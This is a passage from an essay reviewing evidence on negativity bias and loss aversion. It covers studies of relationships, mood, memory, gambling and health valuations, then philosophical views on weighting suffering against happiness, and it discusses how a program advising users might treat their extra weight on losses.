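This matters for a system that learns from people's judgments of one another. If raters mark someone down heavily for a lie, the system may infer that they care ten times as much about harm as about benefit, when the raters have only drawn a sensible conclusion about that person's character. Rozin and Royzman also note that Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis (2000) found no negativity bias when they compared wholly good descriptions of a person with wholly bad ones. The bias appeared in studies whose descriptions mixed good and bad, so it is a case of dominance rather than potency.

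### Close relationships

Wills, Weiss and Patterson (1974) asked participants to report their spouse's behaviour and their own satisfaction every day for two weeks. Pleasant acts were about three times as common as unpleasant ones, but unpleasant acts accounted for 65 per cent of the explained variation in satisfaction and pleasant acts for 25 per cent. If the two varied independently, a typical change in the number of unpleasant acts went with a change in satisfaction about 1.6 times as large (the square root of 65/25) as a typical change in the number of pleasant acts. The ratio per act could be higher still, depending on how much each count varied.

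Huston and colleagues (2001) followed couples for more than a decade. They found that couples who later divorced had been more negative toward each other early on than couples who stayed happily married, but the two groups had not differed significantly in their early love and affection.

John Gottman proposed that to succeed, a relationship needs at least five good interactions for each bad one. Baumeister and colleagues infer that a bad interaction is on average five times as powerful as a good one, but this doesn't follow unless couples split up exactly when the bad outweighs the good. Suppose an insult had only twice the weight of a kindness. Two kindnesses would offset it, but if couples needed three more for each insult to stay together, the ratio would still be five to one.

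Corns suggests instead that an insult from a partner has a large effect because people don't expect one, whereas they do expect hugs. None of these studies separates how bad an act is from how surprising it is. Researchers also can't randomly assign couples to insult each other, so some of the negativity may be a symptom of a marriage that was already failing.

### Life events and everyday mood

The best-known study of adaptation is by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), who interviewed lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group. About a year after the event, the winners were no happier than the comparison group, while the accident victims were significantly less happy. Many psychologists concluded that people get used to good fortune faster than to bad.

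The study doesn't establish that people adapt more slowly to bad events than to good ones. Baumeister and colleagues concede that no one can say whether winning a lottery is as large an event as becoming paralysed. Paralysis also causes new difficulties every day, so a victim may be unhappy about those rather than slow to get over the accident. And the researchers interviewed people only afterwards, so they couldn't measure how much anyone's happiness had changed. Rozin and Royzman considered making slower adaptation to bad events a fifth component of negativity bias but decided against it, partly for lack of evidence.

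Diary studies avoid part of the problem by counting all the events of an ordinary day. David and colleagues (1997) found that good events raised good mood about as much as bad events raised bad mood. But bad events also affected good mood, while good events did not affect bad mood. Sheldon, Ryan and Reis (1996) found that people tended to feel worse the day after a bad day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. Something else, such as an illness or a deadline, could have caused both bad days.

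These effects are compatible with people feeling good most of the time. When researchers prompt people at random moments to report how they feel, a method called experience sampling, people report good feelings much more often than bad ones. People also use positive words more often than negative ones in everyday language, even though dictionaries contain more distinct words for bad emotions.

### Memory

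The two reviews disagree about memory. Baumeister and colleagues cite a study by Finkenauer and Rimé (1998), who asked people to recall a recent, important emotional event that they had either told others about or kept secret. Bad events outnumbered good ones by about four to one. Some of this imbalance may come from the question, since people have more reason to keep a bad event secret.

Rozin and Royzman think most of the evidence suggests that people remember good things better than bad ones, although this is awkward for their own theory. They rely mainly on Matlin and Stang (1978), who reviewed well over 100 findings, most of which showed an advantage for pleasant material. People have more good events to remember, but that can't fully explain the advantage, because it persisted when researchers checked people's recall against diaries they had kept at the time. Matlin and Stang also found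 that the advantage grew with the delay before recall.

The effect of delay fits the fading affect bias, in which the unpleasant feeling attached to a memory tends to weaken faster than a pleasant one. Shelley Taylor's explanation is that people work to play down bad events once the immediate threat has passed. A bad event could therefore dominate the next day but hurt much less within a year. Surveys that ask people to look back will miss some of the pain they felt at the time. They may also miss some of the pleasure, since Thomas and Diener (1990) found that people underestimate how often they felt good but not how often they felt bad.

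### How gains and losses feel

Ordinary bad and good events differ in many ways besides being bad or good, but a £5 loss and a £5 gain are easy to match. According to Baumeister and colleagues, people who imagine losing a sum report more distress than people who imagine winning it report joy. The result can differ when people win or lose real money.

Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, measured feelings and choices in the same 56 people. In one task, participants learned how much they could win or lose, between £0.20 and £12, and then chose between two shapes. One shape led to that gain or loss, and the other led to nothing. In some rounds, participants rated beforehand how happy or unhappy they expected the result to make them, and in others how they felt afterwards. In a separate task, they made about 300 choices between a sure amount and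 a 50-50 bet.

The researchers compared ten formulas for how feelings depended on money. Prospect theory's value function with λ set to 1 fit best. It puts the change in feeling at βx^ρ for a gain of x pounds and at −βx^ρ for an equal loss, where β is the size of the change for £1 and ρ corresponds to α. Adding separate values for gains and losses didn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters, and a direct comparison of the ratings found no difference either (p = 0.92). The average ρ was 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for actual ones, so people overestimated the effect of larger gains and losses. With the average parameters, the formula gives a £10 win an expected score of 2.79 and an actual score of 2.18.

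The same people were loss averse when they chose. Charpentier and colleagues predicted each choice from the feelings, allowing feelings about gains and losses to have different weights. In bets that mixed a gain with a loss, participants gave more weight to the feeling about the loss. When they chose among gains only or losses only, the weights didn't differ. For example, someone might be offered an even chance of winning £10 or losing £6. The average formula for expected feelings gives the win a score of 2.79 and the loss −2.14, so she would accept if she weighted the two equally. If she gave the feeling about the loss more than 1.3 times as much weight as the feeling about the win, she would refuse, even though she expected the win to please her more than the loss would hurt.

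A program that inferred her feelings from this refusal would wrongly predict that losing would affect her more than winning. If she faces hundreds of such bets and cares only about how they feel, she would do better to accept them. Her refusal still may not be a mistake, since people can have reasons for caution besides how a loss will feel.

The result is limited because participants were betting from £12 that the researchers had given them, and Charpentier and colleagues mention an earlier study, with a hypothetical $200 at stake, in which losses did feel worse than gains. The symmetry also appeared in a replication that used the same one-sided scale for gains and losses, which makes it less of a worry that people use the happy and unhappy halves of a rating scale differently.

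### Surprise and momentary happiness

Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) modelled how happiness changes from moment to moment while people gamble. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* gives a version of their equation, which apart from a term for slow drift is:

happiness(t) = β₀ + β₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + β₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + β₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Each sum runs over the rounds j up to the current round, t. CR is a guaranteed reward the person chose, EV is the average value of a bet the person chose, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the bet's actual result minus EV. The factor γ makes older rounds count for less. In several groups of participants, prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* records a successful replication of the original study in 2021.

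The equation gives good and bad surprises the same weight, so its good fit doesn't test whether bad surprises hurt more. But it shows how an apparent negativity bias can arise without any extra weight on the bad. Suppose a bet pays £10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Its average value is £9, so a win is a pleasant surprise of £1 and a miss is an unpleasant surprise of £9. In ten typical rounds, the player has nine slightly good surprises and one very bad one, which add up to zero.

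Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, varied the size and the probability of rewards independently. Happiness depended on surprise about whether a reward came, not on the size of the reward. The example still works with this correction, because the surprises become +0.1 and −0.9, which still cancel on average. Rusk (2022), in *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing*, built a computer model of emotion around prediction errors, and it also produced frequent pleasant emotions and rarer but stronger unpleasant ones. A simulation can't establish that human emotions work this way, but this one makes surprise a serious alternative to badness as an explanation of the diary findings.

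### Is there one general principle?

Corns, a philosopher, argued in 2018 that psychologists should reject the general claim that bad is stronger than good. She objects that "strength" has many meanings and that "good" and "bad" are unclear. For example, a colleague's detailed criticism of a draft is unpleasant but beneficial, so the definition in the 2001 review counts it as both good and bad. The review also sometimes treats emotions as effects that show how strong an event was, and sometimes as the causes being tested.

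Corns's most damaging point is that a fair comparison requires a good and a bad event of equal magnitude. Without an agreed way to measure magnitude, a critic can say that any bad event with a larger effect was simply the larger event, so no result could confirm or refute the principle. She adds that many of the findings have other explanations. Bad events may be more informative, less expected or more momentous, or the task may favour negative responses.

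The marble experiment holds up well against Corns's criticism. It compared winning and losing equal numbers of marbles, and measured strength by how long a child held back. Her claim that nothing could count as evidence is true of the slogan that bad is stronger than good, but not of a test like this one. Pratto and John's experiment also holds up well, because they controlled for how extreme and how common the traits were. The findings on marriage are more vulnerable, because people's expectations could explain them. The lottery study fails at the first step because it didn't compare matched events. Impressions of people fit Corns's account best, because how informative a trait is, unlike how bad it is, predicts when a good trait will outweigh a bad one.

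Baumeister still holds that bad is stronger than good if all else is equal. He told Farsides that researchers had looked for exceptions since 2001 but never seemed to produce one. Yet Charpentier and colleagues compared wins and losses of the same amount and found that people felt them equally strongly. Intelligent acts also count for more than stupid ones when people judge someone, which looks like another exception. Baumeister could answer that intelligent acts are more informative, so all else is not equal. But correcting for informativeness would also remove much of the extra weight people give to dishonest acts over honest ones, which he counts as evidence for the principle.

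Corns allows that narrower claims may be true, such as that people learn more easily about events they judge to be bad. She distinguishes this from the claim that people learn more easily about events that harm them, and designers should too. Someone may dwell on a harmless insult and barely notice a slow loss of savings. A system that treats attention as a measure of harm will protect them from the insult instead of the loss.

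### The worst pains and the best pleasures

The worst experiences may also be more intense than the best. Tomasik's evolutionary argument is one reason to expect this. Another is that pain can arise almost anywhere in the body, while only a few places give intense pleasure. Baumeister and colleagues add that trauma has no opposite, as they know of no single good event whose benefits last as long as the harm of one violent assault. Corns suggests epiphanies and revelations as possible opposites, which psychologists may have neglected.

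Measuring feelings directly requires first knowing how widely their intensity varies. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 10, read literally, a 10 is only ten times as intense as a 1.

In a pilot survey, online workers recalled their most intense and second most intense pains, and said how many times worse the first had been. They did the same for pleasures. The median answer was 2 for both, based on 77 clear answers for each. If each step down a person's list halved the intensity, the top experience would be more than 100 times as intense as the one seven steps below it. This estimate is generous, because the largest gap in such a list is often at the top, and the gaps lower down may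 be much smaller. In simulations, the answers also fitted a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, better than a normal one.

The same people's scores from 0 to 10 were much closer together. Their worst pains averaged 9.1 and their second worst 7.7, a ratio of about 1.2. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people use the scale more or less evenly up to 8 or 9, then squeeze everything worse into what remains. Some specialists already read pain scores this way. On a scale for cluster headaches, an attack at level 10 is supposed to be ten times as intense as one at level 5. A medical program that took the scores literally would treat an hour at 10 as equal to two hours at 5, rather than the ten hours implied by the specialists' reading.

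The survey was small and relied on people's memory and their ability to put numbers on extreme feelings. About a dozen respondents in each half scored their second most intense experience above their most intense one, and the researchers excluded them when comparing the two kinds of answer. Some people may also have said "ten times worse" for emphasis.

Ratios within pain and within pleasure don't put the two on a common scale. If someone's two worst pains had intensities of 1,000 and 500, and her two greatest pleasures 10 and 5, she would report a ratio of 2 for each. The scores from 0 to 10 don't help, because pain and pleasure each have their own maximum. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy leave possible asymmetries between the two to a larger survey. The worst pains are plausibly more intense than the best pleasures, but the evidence is indirect, and how much such a difference would matter morally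 depends on arguments about value.

| Domain | Direction of the asymmetry | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Bad stronger, at least for character traits | Moderate; one well-controlled experiment |
| Learning | Bad often stronger, but not in pooled conditioning data | Mixed; few studies match good and bad |
| Impressions of people | Bad stronger for honesty, good stronger for ability | Good, but information explains much of it |
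| Close relationships | Bad stronger | Consistent, but correlational |
| Adaptation to life events | Bad may last longer | Weak; events not matched |
| Everyday mood | Bad spreads further and lasts longer; good is more frequent | Moderate; surprise not ruled out |
| Memory | Good favoured, more so after a delay | Moderate; reviewers disagree |
| Feelings about small sums | About equal | Fairly good up to £12; unclear for large sums |
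| Extremes of intensity | Pain may reach further than pleasure | Weak; no common scale |

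## Tests for whether the extra weight on losses is a mistake

When the woman refuses an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100, she may be making a mistake, but the refusal alone can't show it. A designer could check whether she chooses the same way when the same outcomes are described differently, whether losses hurt as much as she expected, whether she would still refuse if she saw the bet as one of many, and whether she stands by the refusal after thinking it over. It makes sense to test the wording first, because that takes only a few more choices, and to ask for her considered opinion last, when she can see the results of the other tests.

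### Does the choice flip when the description changes?

As before, λ affects her choice only if she already thinks of a sure sum as hers. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, gives the example of a choice between two competition prizes, €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. With α = 1 and λ = 2, if she sees both prizes as gains, the lottery scores 125 against 100 for the sure prize, and she takes the lottery. If she already counts the €100 as hers, the lottery scores 75 − 100 = −25 against 0 for the sure prize, and she keeps the €100.

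Diminishing marginal utility can't explain the flip. It means that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has more, so it depends only on how much she ends up with, and the final amounts are the same both times. If she refuses under both descriptions, she may well have a reason to do with the outcomes themselves, and the program should look for it before correcting anything.

Health economists found flips like this in their surveys. In one kind of question, they name a health condition and ask what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living with the condition for certain. In the other, they name the chance and ask which condition would be as good. People often prefer a condition to a gamble when they answer the first kind, but prefer the same gamble to the same condition when they answer the second. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in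 *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, attributed the flips to loss aversion. When a question offers a condition for certain, people take that condition as their reference point, so death becomes a loss.

Some flips don't depend on λ, however. In a famous problem, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same certain outcome is described as 400 people dying, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) points out that this isn't loss aversion, because the second version offers no gain to compare the losses with. The value function predicts both answers from α alone. With α = 0.88, the certain 400 deaths score about 5 per cent worse than the gamble, whatever the value of λ.

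Inertia is another possible cause. Collins describes an experiment in which Gal and Rucker gave people either a pen or a chocolate bar. Most people kept what they had when asked whether they wanted to swap. But when they had to choose between keeping and swapping, about the same proportion chose the pen whichever item they had started with. A designer should therefore make the woman choose actively under both descriptions. That still wouldn't be conclusive, because the new wording in the experiment may also have changed what people saw as their starting point.

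A flip also doesn't show which of the two choices is the mistake. Sugden compares the two views of the prize to the drawing that people can see as either a vase or two faces, where neither way is correct. The flip shows that the program's record of her refusals depends on wording, but not that she "really" wants the lottery.

### Did the loss hurt as much as she expected?

Someone who refuses a bet because she expects a loss to make her miserable is relying on a prediction that may be wrong. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments that tested such predictions.

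In the first study, 54 people took part in a card-guessing game. Some played with $5 from the experimenters and finished either $4 up or $4 down. Others watched a computer play and predicted how they would have felt. The watchers expected a loss to change their mood more than a win. But the players who lost were much less unhappy than the watchers had predicted, and the players who won were no happier than those who lost. With only about a dozen players in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference between winners and losers.

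The second experiment is better because the same people made predictions and then gambled. Kermer and colleagues gave 51 students $5 each and tossed a coin to decide whether they would win another $5 or lose $3. In a pretest, 16 of 21 people had refused to risk $3 on these terms. The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. The winners predicted their feelings accurately, but the losers felt better than they had expected, immediately and ten minutes later.

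Some of the students also predicted what they would be thinking about. The dozen of these who lost hadn't foreseen how easily they would console themselves. Of them, 63 per cent had expected to think about their disappointment, but only 29 per cent did. And 42 per cent had expected to think about the $2 they had still made, but 75 per cent did.

To use the test, the program can ask the woman for a forecast and then record how she feels. Suppose she predicts that winning £150 will raise her mood by 5 points and that losing £100 will lower it by 8. The average effect of the bet on her mood is then ½ × 5 − ½ × 8 = −1.5 points, and she refuses. If past losses of this size have lowered her mood by only 4 points, the average is +0.5. Her refusal then rests on a false belief, which the program can correct without judging her values.

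Later evidence partly supports this explanation. *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* (a study of investors' reactions to their portfolios) found a λ of about 2.2 for the returns investors expected, but only about 1.2, statistically indistinguishable from 1, for the returns they had experienced. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) cite two studies in which people's happiness after gains and losses was unrelated to how loss averse their choices were. But people don't always expect losses to feel worse. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, call the results of rating studies "decidedly mixed", since some found larger ratings for losses, some for gains, and some no difference. Charpentier and colleagues' participants expected equal feelings and were still loss averse, so bad forecasting can't explain their choices.

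The main contrary evidence comes from income. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* used surveys of 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in the United Kingdom, and found that a fall in income affected people's wellbeing more than an equal rise. Diminishing marginal utility did not account for the difference. A fall in income may come with a lost job or an illness, which could explain some of the effect. Still, these people lost their own money and had to live with the loss, whereas Kermer's students lost $3 of a $5 gift. Kermer and colleagues accept that losing $7,500 might hurt more than winning $10,000 pleases, though probably less than people expect. A program that finds its user overestimates how much a £10 loss will hurt shouldn't assume she also overestimates how much a pay cut would.

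### Does the extra weight shrink when she sees many bets together?

Someone who judges each bet separately can turn down a series that she would accept as a whole. With α = 1 and λ = 2, one £150 bet scores −25, so three judged one at a time score −75. If she judges the three bets together, she can end up £450 or £200 ahead, or £50 or £300 behind, with chances of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The gains add 131.25 and the losses, counted double, subtract 112.5, so the series scores +18.75 and she accepts it.

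Her λ is 2 throughout. If she made a mistake, it was considering the bets separately, and the program can correct it by showing her the combined results. She would almost certainly come out ahead over a hundred such bets. If she refuses single bets but accepts packages, the program has reason to accept single bets on her behalf whenever it expects many more of them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that repetition matters. Collins reports that Yechiam and Hochman surveyed experiments in which people chose repeatedly, and found no loss aversion. But the people in these experiments also learned the odds from feedback instead of being told them, so repetition may not have been the cause. Collins also reports Ert and Erev's finding that loss aversion tends to appear in long experiments that give no feedback and make the average payoff hard to work out. Making many choices in a row is evidently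 not the same as seeing their combined results. To learn how much the total matters, a designer would have to show the same person both a single bet and the table of combined results.

The test can also mislead when stakes grow and shrink with a person's wealth. Suppose each bet gives her an even chance of gaining 60 per cent or losing 50 per cent of everything she has. The average result is a gain of 5 per cent, but one win and one loss leave her with 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of what she started with, and five of each leave her with about a third. Seeing many of these bets together should make her more cautious, even with a λ of 1.

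### Does she stand by it after reflection?

Bleichrodt and colleagues recommended using a formula to correct people's answers for bias only when interactive sessions weren't possible. In such a session, an interviewer shows someone that her choices conflict and asks her to reconsider.

*Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) reports interviews with 150 members of the Dutch public that came close to this. The interviewers asked how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. Someone who answers eight years values the condition at 0.8, on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. Loss aversion should push these values up, because people who hate giving up years of life will give up too few. The interviewers then showed each person the values their answers implied,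 explained that such values help decide which treatments get funding, and let them change the values.

Depending on the health condition, between 38 and 69 per cent of people kept their original value. For most of the six conditions, more people lowered the value than raised it, and most changes went in the direction that a correction for loss aversion predicts. But people changed their values by less than the correction did. For a condition with medium problems in self-care, daily activities and mood, the average value was 0.80 before reflection and 0.76 after it, while the correction gave 0.70 or 0.67, depending on its assumptions. Either the correction is too large, or people stayed too close to the number on the screen. The interviewers also asked only about the values, never about loss aversion, so someone who kept her 0.8 wasn't necessarily endorsing extra weight on losses.

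People may also change their minds as they learn more. In five samples totaling 17,720 people, Mrkva and colleagues found less loss aversion among people who had more knowledge and experience of the domain. This suggests that information reduces the asymmetry, though experienced people may differ from others in many ways. Chapman and colleagues, by contrast, found that loss aversion was more common among people who reasoned well. A designer therefore can't safely guess what a better-informed version of the woman would want.

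It is better to inform the actual woman. The program could tell her that 24 refusals in a year cost her £600 on average, that her last two losses upset her less than she had predicted, and that she accepted the same bet when the screen showed final balances. If she understands the cost and still wants the program to refuse such bets, the case for calling her caution a bias is weak. Her answer may depend on the wording of the question, so the program should ask more than once, in different words.

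### When extra weight on losses is reasonable

She may have good reasons to refuse, such as the risk of eviction if the £100 is her rent money. That risk depends on her total wealth, so it would disappear if someone gave her another £1,000. Ordinary diminishing marginal utility also depends on total wealth, but Rabin's argument implies that it is usually too weak to explain refusals of small bets. If the value of money to her grew with its logarithm, a common assumption, she would refuse the £150 bet only if she owned less than £300. Loss aversion in the strict sense would make her refuse it even with £100,000 in the bank.

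Irreversible harm is another good reason to give losses extra weight. Someone who turns down a favourable bet can usually find another, but she can't count on getting back her sight, or all her capital, if she loses it.

Disappointment can also justify giving losses extra weight, if it really happens. Kermer and colleagues accept that if losing $100 is severely distressing and gaining $200 is only slightly pleasant, it is rational to refuse a bet with an even chance of each. In that case, the loss multiplier λ partly reflects real distress. But if a program already includes that distress in its estimate of how the person will feel, it should not also multiply the loss by λ, because that would count the distress twice.

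People also build commitments around what they have. A family whose income falls by £300 a month may have to break a lease or take a child out of nursery, whereas a family whose income rises by £300 has no comparable arrangements to undo. This may partly explain why falls in income affect wellbeing more than rises do. If so, the starting point affects the family's welfare and isn't just a way of describing the outcomes. The asymmetry should also be smaller when people have had time to plan for the loss.

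A program with λ set to 1 would still count the eviction, the lost sight and the broken lease if it modelled them. But many programs record only sums of money, so a high λ may be the only sign of such consequences in their data. A designer who resets it to 1 would then discard that information.

### Correcting a value for loss aversion

Health economists need a number for how good it is to live with a condition, so that they can compare treatments. The method of Bleichrodt and colleagues removes the effect of loss aversion from that number. Sugden explains that they intended it only for cases where the difference between gain and loss is purely a matter of framing, which rules out the family's broken lease. For a patient with chronic back pain, it works like this:

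1. The interviewer asks her to compare living with the pain for certain with a treatment that either cures her or kills her. Suppose she is indifferent when the chance of a cure is 0.8.
2. With death at 0 and full health at 1, the treatment is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The standard method therefore gives living with the pain a value, u, of 0.8.
3. The correction assumes that she takes living with the pain as her reference point. A cure is then a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u, which she multiplies by λ. Since she is indifferent, 0.8 × (1 − u) = λ × 0.2 × u.
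4. With λ = 2, this becomes 0.8 − 0.8u = 0.4u, so u is about 0.67.
5. The analyst uses 0.67 to compare treatments, and from then on counts gains and losses equally.

For any chance of a cure p, the corrected value is

u = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

In *QALYs without bias*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) give the full version, which replaces p and 1 − p with the weights the person puts on those chances. They estimate λ from separate questions about gaining and losing years of life, which match sure gains with sure losses much as Bleichrodt and L'Haridon did with money.

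The correction can change decisions. It raises the value of a cure that lasts 20 years from 20 × (1 − 0.8) = 4 years of full health to about 6.7. Suppose the same patient is offered an operation with a 75 per cent chance of a cure and a 25 per cent chance of death. She should refuse it at the original value of 0.8 and accept it at the corrected value of 0.67, although she has said that she would need an 80 per cent chance of a cure.

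One argument for the correction is that it makes different methods agree. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, it removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of survey question. Lipman and colleagues tested 97 students, whose median λ was 2. Before correction, the average value for the mildest of three conditions was 0.75 with the gamble method and 0.67 with the method that trades off years of life. After full correction, the values were 0.51 and 0.49, and the methods did not differ significantly for any of the conditions.

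But two methods can give the same wrong number. The official Dutch value for that mild condition is 0.876, so the correction moved the students' answers further from it. The students were young and healthy, which may explain part of the gap. The results also depend heavily on the assumed reference point. For the worst condition in the Dutch interviews, Lipman and colleagues started from an average of −0.68, meaning worse than being dead. The corrected average was −0.94 under one assumption and −3.41 under another.

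### The objection that there is no true preference

Critics of correction object to cases like the operation, where a program that relied on 0.67 would recommend surgery the patient has said she would refuse. The justification would be that 0.67 reflects her true preference better than her own answer does. This is paternalistic, and it is worse if no such preference exists.

Sugden argues that nothing in the data shows that a person whose choices conflict has a consistent underlying ranking of her options. Expected utility theory, the usual standard for consistent choice under risk, requires her choices to fit together, but many different rankings would satisfy it, and the theory doesn't imply that one of them is her true ranking. He imagines someone who leans toward one option under one description and toward the other under another, has no firm preference between them, and sees no need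 to reconsider. Analysts also have to decide which parts of a person's behaviour to call biases. Bleichrodt and colleagues remove the extra weight on losses (λ) and the distortion of probabilities but keep the curvature of utility as part of what she values. Tversky and Kahneman traced some of that curvature to the way people respond to changes from a reference point, which an analyst could just as well call a bias.

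Sugden also offers a defence of the method, which he calls regularisation. A health service has to choose between treatments and must give citizens consistent reasons, even though citizens have no duty to give it consistent answers. It can therefore turn their choices into a consistent measure of welfare without saying that anyone made an error. He thinks the same may apply when people delegate complex decisions, as when a client asks a financial adviser to build a portfolio that suits her attitude to risk. Officials may even use such a measure to influence people's private choices, so long as they admit that the standard of consistency is their own.

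This is a good defence of the savings program, because the woman has asked it to decide for her. It is weaker for the operation, because the patient can be asked. Regularisation also doesn't have to set λ to 1. Sugden mentions that one could instead fit a consistent model directly to all of a person's choices, and he leaves open which approach is better. If the patient's answers to one kind of question put living with the pain at 0.8 and her answers to the other kind put it at 0.67, a model that weighted them equally would give about 0.73.

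*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with context. It also denies that a rational agent must maximize expected utility, which removes the usual argument that λ = 1 is the rational value. It proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than preferences, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

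Under this approach, the program should do what a good adviser would do, rather than match the woman's λ or replace it with 1. For a portfolio of many small investments, this probably means explaining the combined odds, agreeing on a limit to her losses, and then accepting favourable bets that she would have refused one at a time. A good medical assistant would explain the 75 per cent operation just as carefully, and would book it only if the patient agreed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach still depends on people agreeing about what a good adviser does, and clients, regulators and developers may disagree about how cautious an adviser should be.

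## Is suffering worse than equal happiness is good?

Philosophers disagree about whether suffering is worse than equal happiness is good, and much of their disagreement is about value rather than fact. Some give a pain and an equally intense pleasure the same weight, while others give the pain more. Some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for certain pains, or that happiness is only freedom from suffering. A designer who wants a system to weight bad outcomes by their effect on welfare has to pick one of these positions, because λ only describes how people make choices.

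The extra weight can also apply either to how much a pain lowers Mira's own welfare (the welfare asymmetry) or to how much reason other people have to prevent it (the moral asymmetry). Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve give a medical case that separates welfare from moral priority. A young woman has even odds of developing a slight difficulty with walking or a condition that leaves her mostly bedridden, and she can take a treatment for only one in advance. In surveys, people are about indifferent between the two treatments, which suggests that both are worth the same to her. But when some people will get the mild condition and others the severe one, respondents would rather treat one severe case than a few hundred mild ones. A program that advises one patient may therefore need different weights from a program that divides a hospital's budget.

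### Counting them equally

Classical hedonists gave pleasure and pain equal weight. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, attributes to Jeremy Bentham the view that a unit of enjoyment raises wellbeing by as much as a unit of suffering lowers it. Sidgwick wrote that equal amounts of pleasure and pain "annihilate each other for purposes of ethical calculation".

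The best argument for giving equal suffering and happiness equal weight is that the person who has the experiences should set the scale. If Mira finds that an hour at −3 and an hour at +3 together leave her no better or worse off, an outsider who counts the pain double replaces her scale with his own. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Tomasik quotes, compares this to calling mushrooms bad for other people because you dislike them yourself.

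*Suffering and happiness* (Vinding, 2020) quotes a thought experiment by Jamie Mayerfeld that is meant to show that it is wrong to give pain and pleasure equal weight. Anaesthetics spare surgical patients agony. Suppose a harmless new drug gave people a joy as intense as that agony. If pleasure and pain count equally, giving the drug to people who already feel fine is as important as giving anaesthetics to patients. Mayerfeld finds it clearly less important. A defender of symmetry can answer that nobody can imagine a joy that intense, so readers are comparing a huge pain with a smaller pleasure. Tomasik suggests shrinking both until people can picture them. He suspects that many would still rather prevent the suffering, but he hasn't surveyed anyone.

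Vinding also objects that symmetry can require torturing one person to give pleasure to enough other people. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that nobody should do this in practice and that such cases are unrealistic. Vinding answers that we face a similar choice whenever we could either prevent extreme suffering or create more happy people. The objection is serious, but it applies to any finite weight on suffering, because if pain counts double, twice as much pleasure would still justify the torture.

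### Giving pain more weight

G. E. Moore thought pain a far worse evil than pleasure is a good, and Thomas Hurka has defended a similar view. Mayerfeld's best argument for it compares suffering with other suffering rather than with pleasure. He judges twelve hours of severe torture worse than a whole lifetime of mild, bleak unhappiness, and concludes that the badness of suffering grows faster than its intensity. Pleasure doesn't seem to work this way, since few people would give up a lifetime of mild pleasures for twelve hours of euphoria. If only pain works this way, then an intense enough pain counts for more than an equally intense pleasure.

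The argument depends on how intense torture is. People may compress the worst pains into the top of their scales, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy found, so torture could be far more intense than it sounds and still be bad only in proportion to its intensity. But eighty years contain about 467,000 waking hours, so torture would have to be roughly 39,000 times as intense as the bleakness. The argument therefore holds even if people's scales are moderately wrong, provided that people can judge such long and extreme experiences at all.

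Shriver relies on neuroscience instead. He argues that people can feel pleasure without wanting more of it, and can want things that give them no pleasure, but that suffering always includes a desire for it to stop. In one study, people preferred solutions with traces of morphine although they reported no extra pleasure from them. But Shriver compares pleasure with suffering, not with pain, and pain can also occur without aversion. He himself describes patients who feel pain and don't mind it. Suffering always includes aversion largely because nobody would call an experience suffering if the person didn't mind it. Even if pleasure and suffering do differ in kind, a designer couldn't tell from that whether the weight should be 1.1 or 10.

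He also cites a 56-day diary study in which people reported more negative than positive feeling on days with similar numbers of good and bad events. This is evidence that bad events cause more feeling, which an accurate record of feelings already includes. James Griffin raised a related difficulty. If it takes three units of pleasure to balance one unit of pain, perhaps we measured the pleasure wrongly and should call it one unit. Shriver answers that such rescaling needs evidence of its own. However, a weight of 3 in the old units and a weight of 1 in the new ones lead to the same decisions. The welfare asymmetry is a distinct claim only if we can measure intensity without already judging value.

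*Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* offers the newer explanation that pain partly defeats its own purpose. A toothache makes someone want to find a dentist but also makes it hard to concentrate on finding one. Pain therefore has a bad effect beyond how it feels, and some pleasures have the same effect. But the effect is instrumentally bad, so a program that already counts the lost concentration shouldn't also give the pain extra weight.

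### Four weights, one choice

Suppose a program can choose between two outcomes. In outcome A, one person has an hour of pain at intensity 10 and some other people each have an hour of pleasure at intensity 1. In outcome B, everyone has a neutral hour, so B scores 0. The table gives A's score for three sizes of the happy group.

| Weight on pain | 15 happy people | 50 happy people | 1,000 happy people |
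|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +40 | +990 |
| 2 | −5 | +30 | +980 |
| Equal to the pain's intensity | −85 | −50 | +900 |
| Lexical threshold at 8 | B is better | B is better | B is better |

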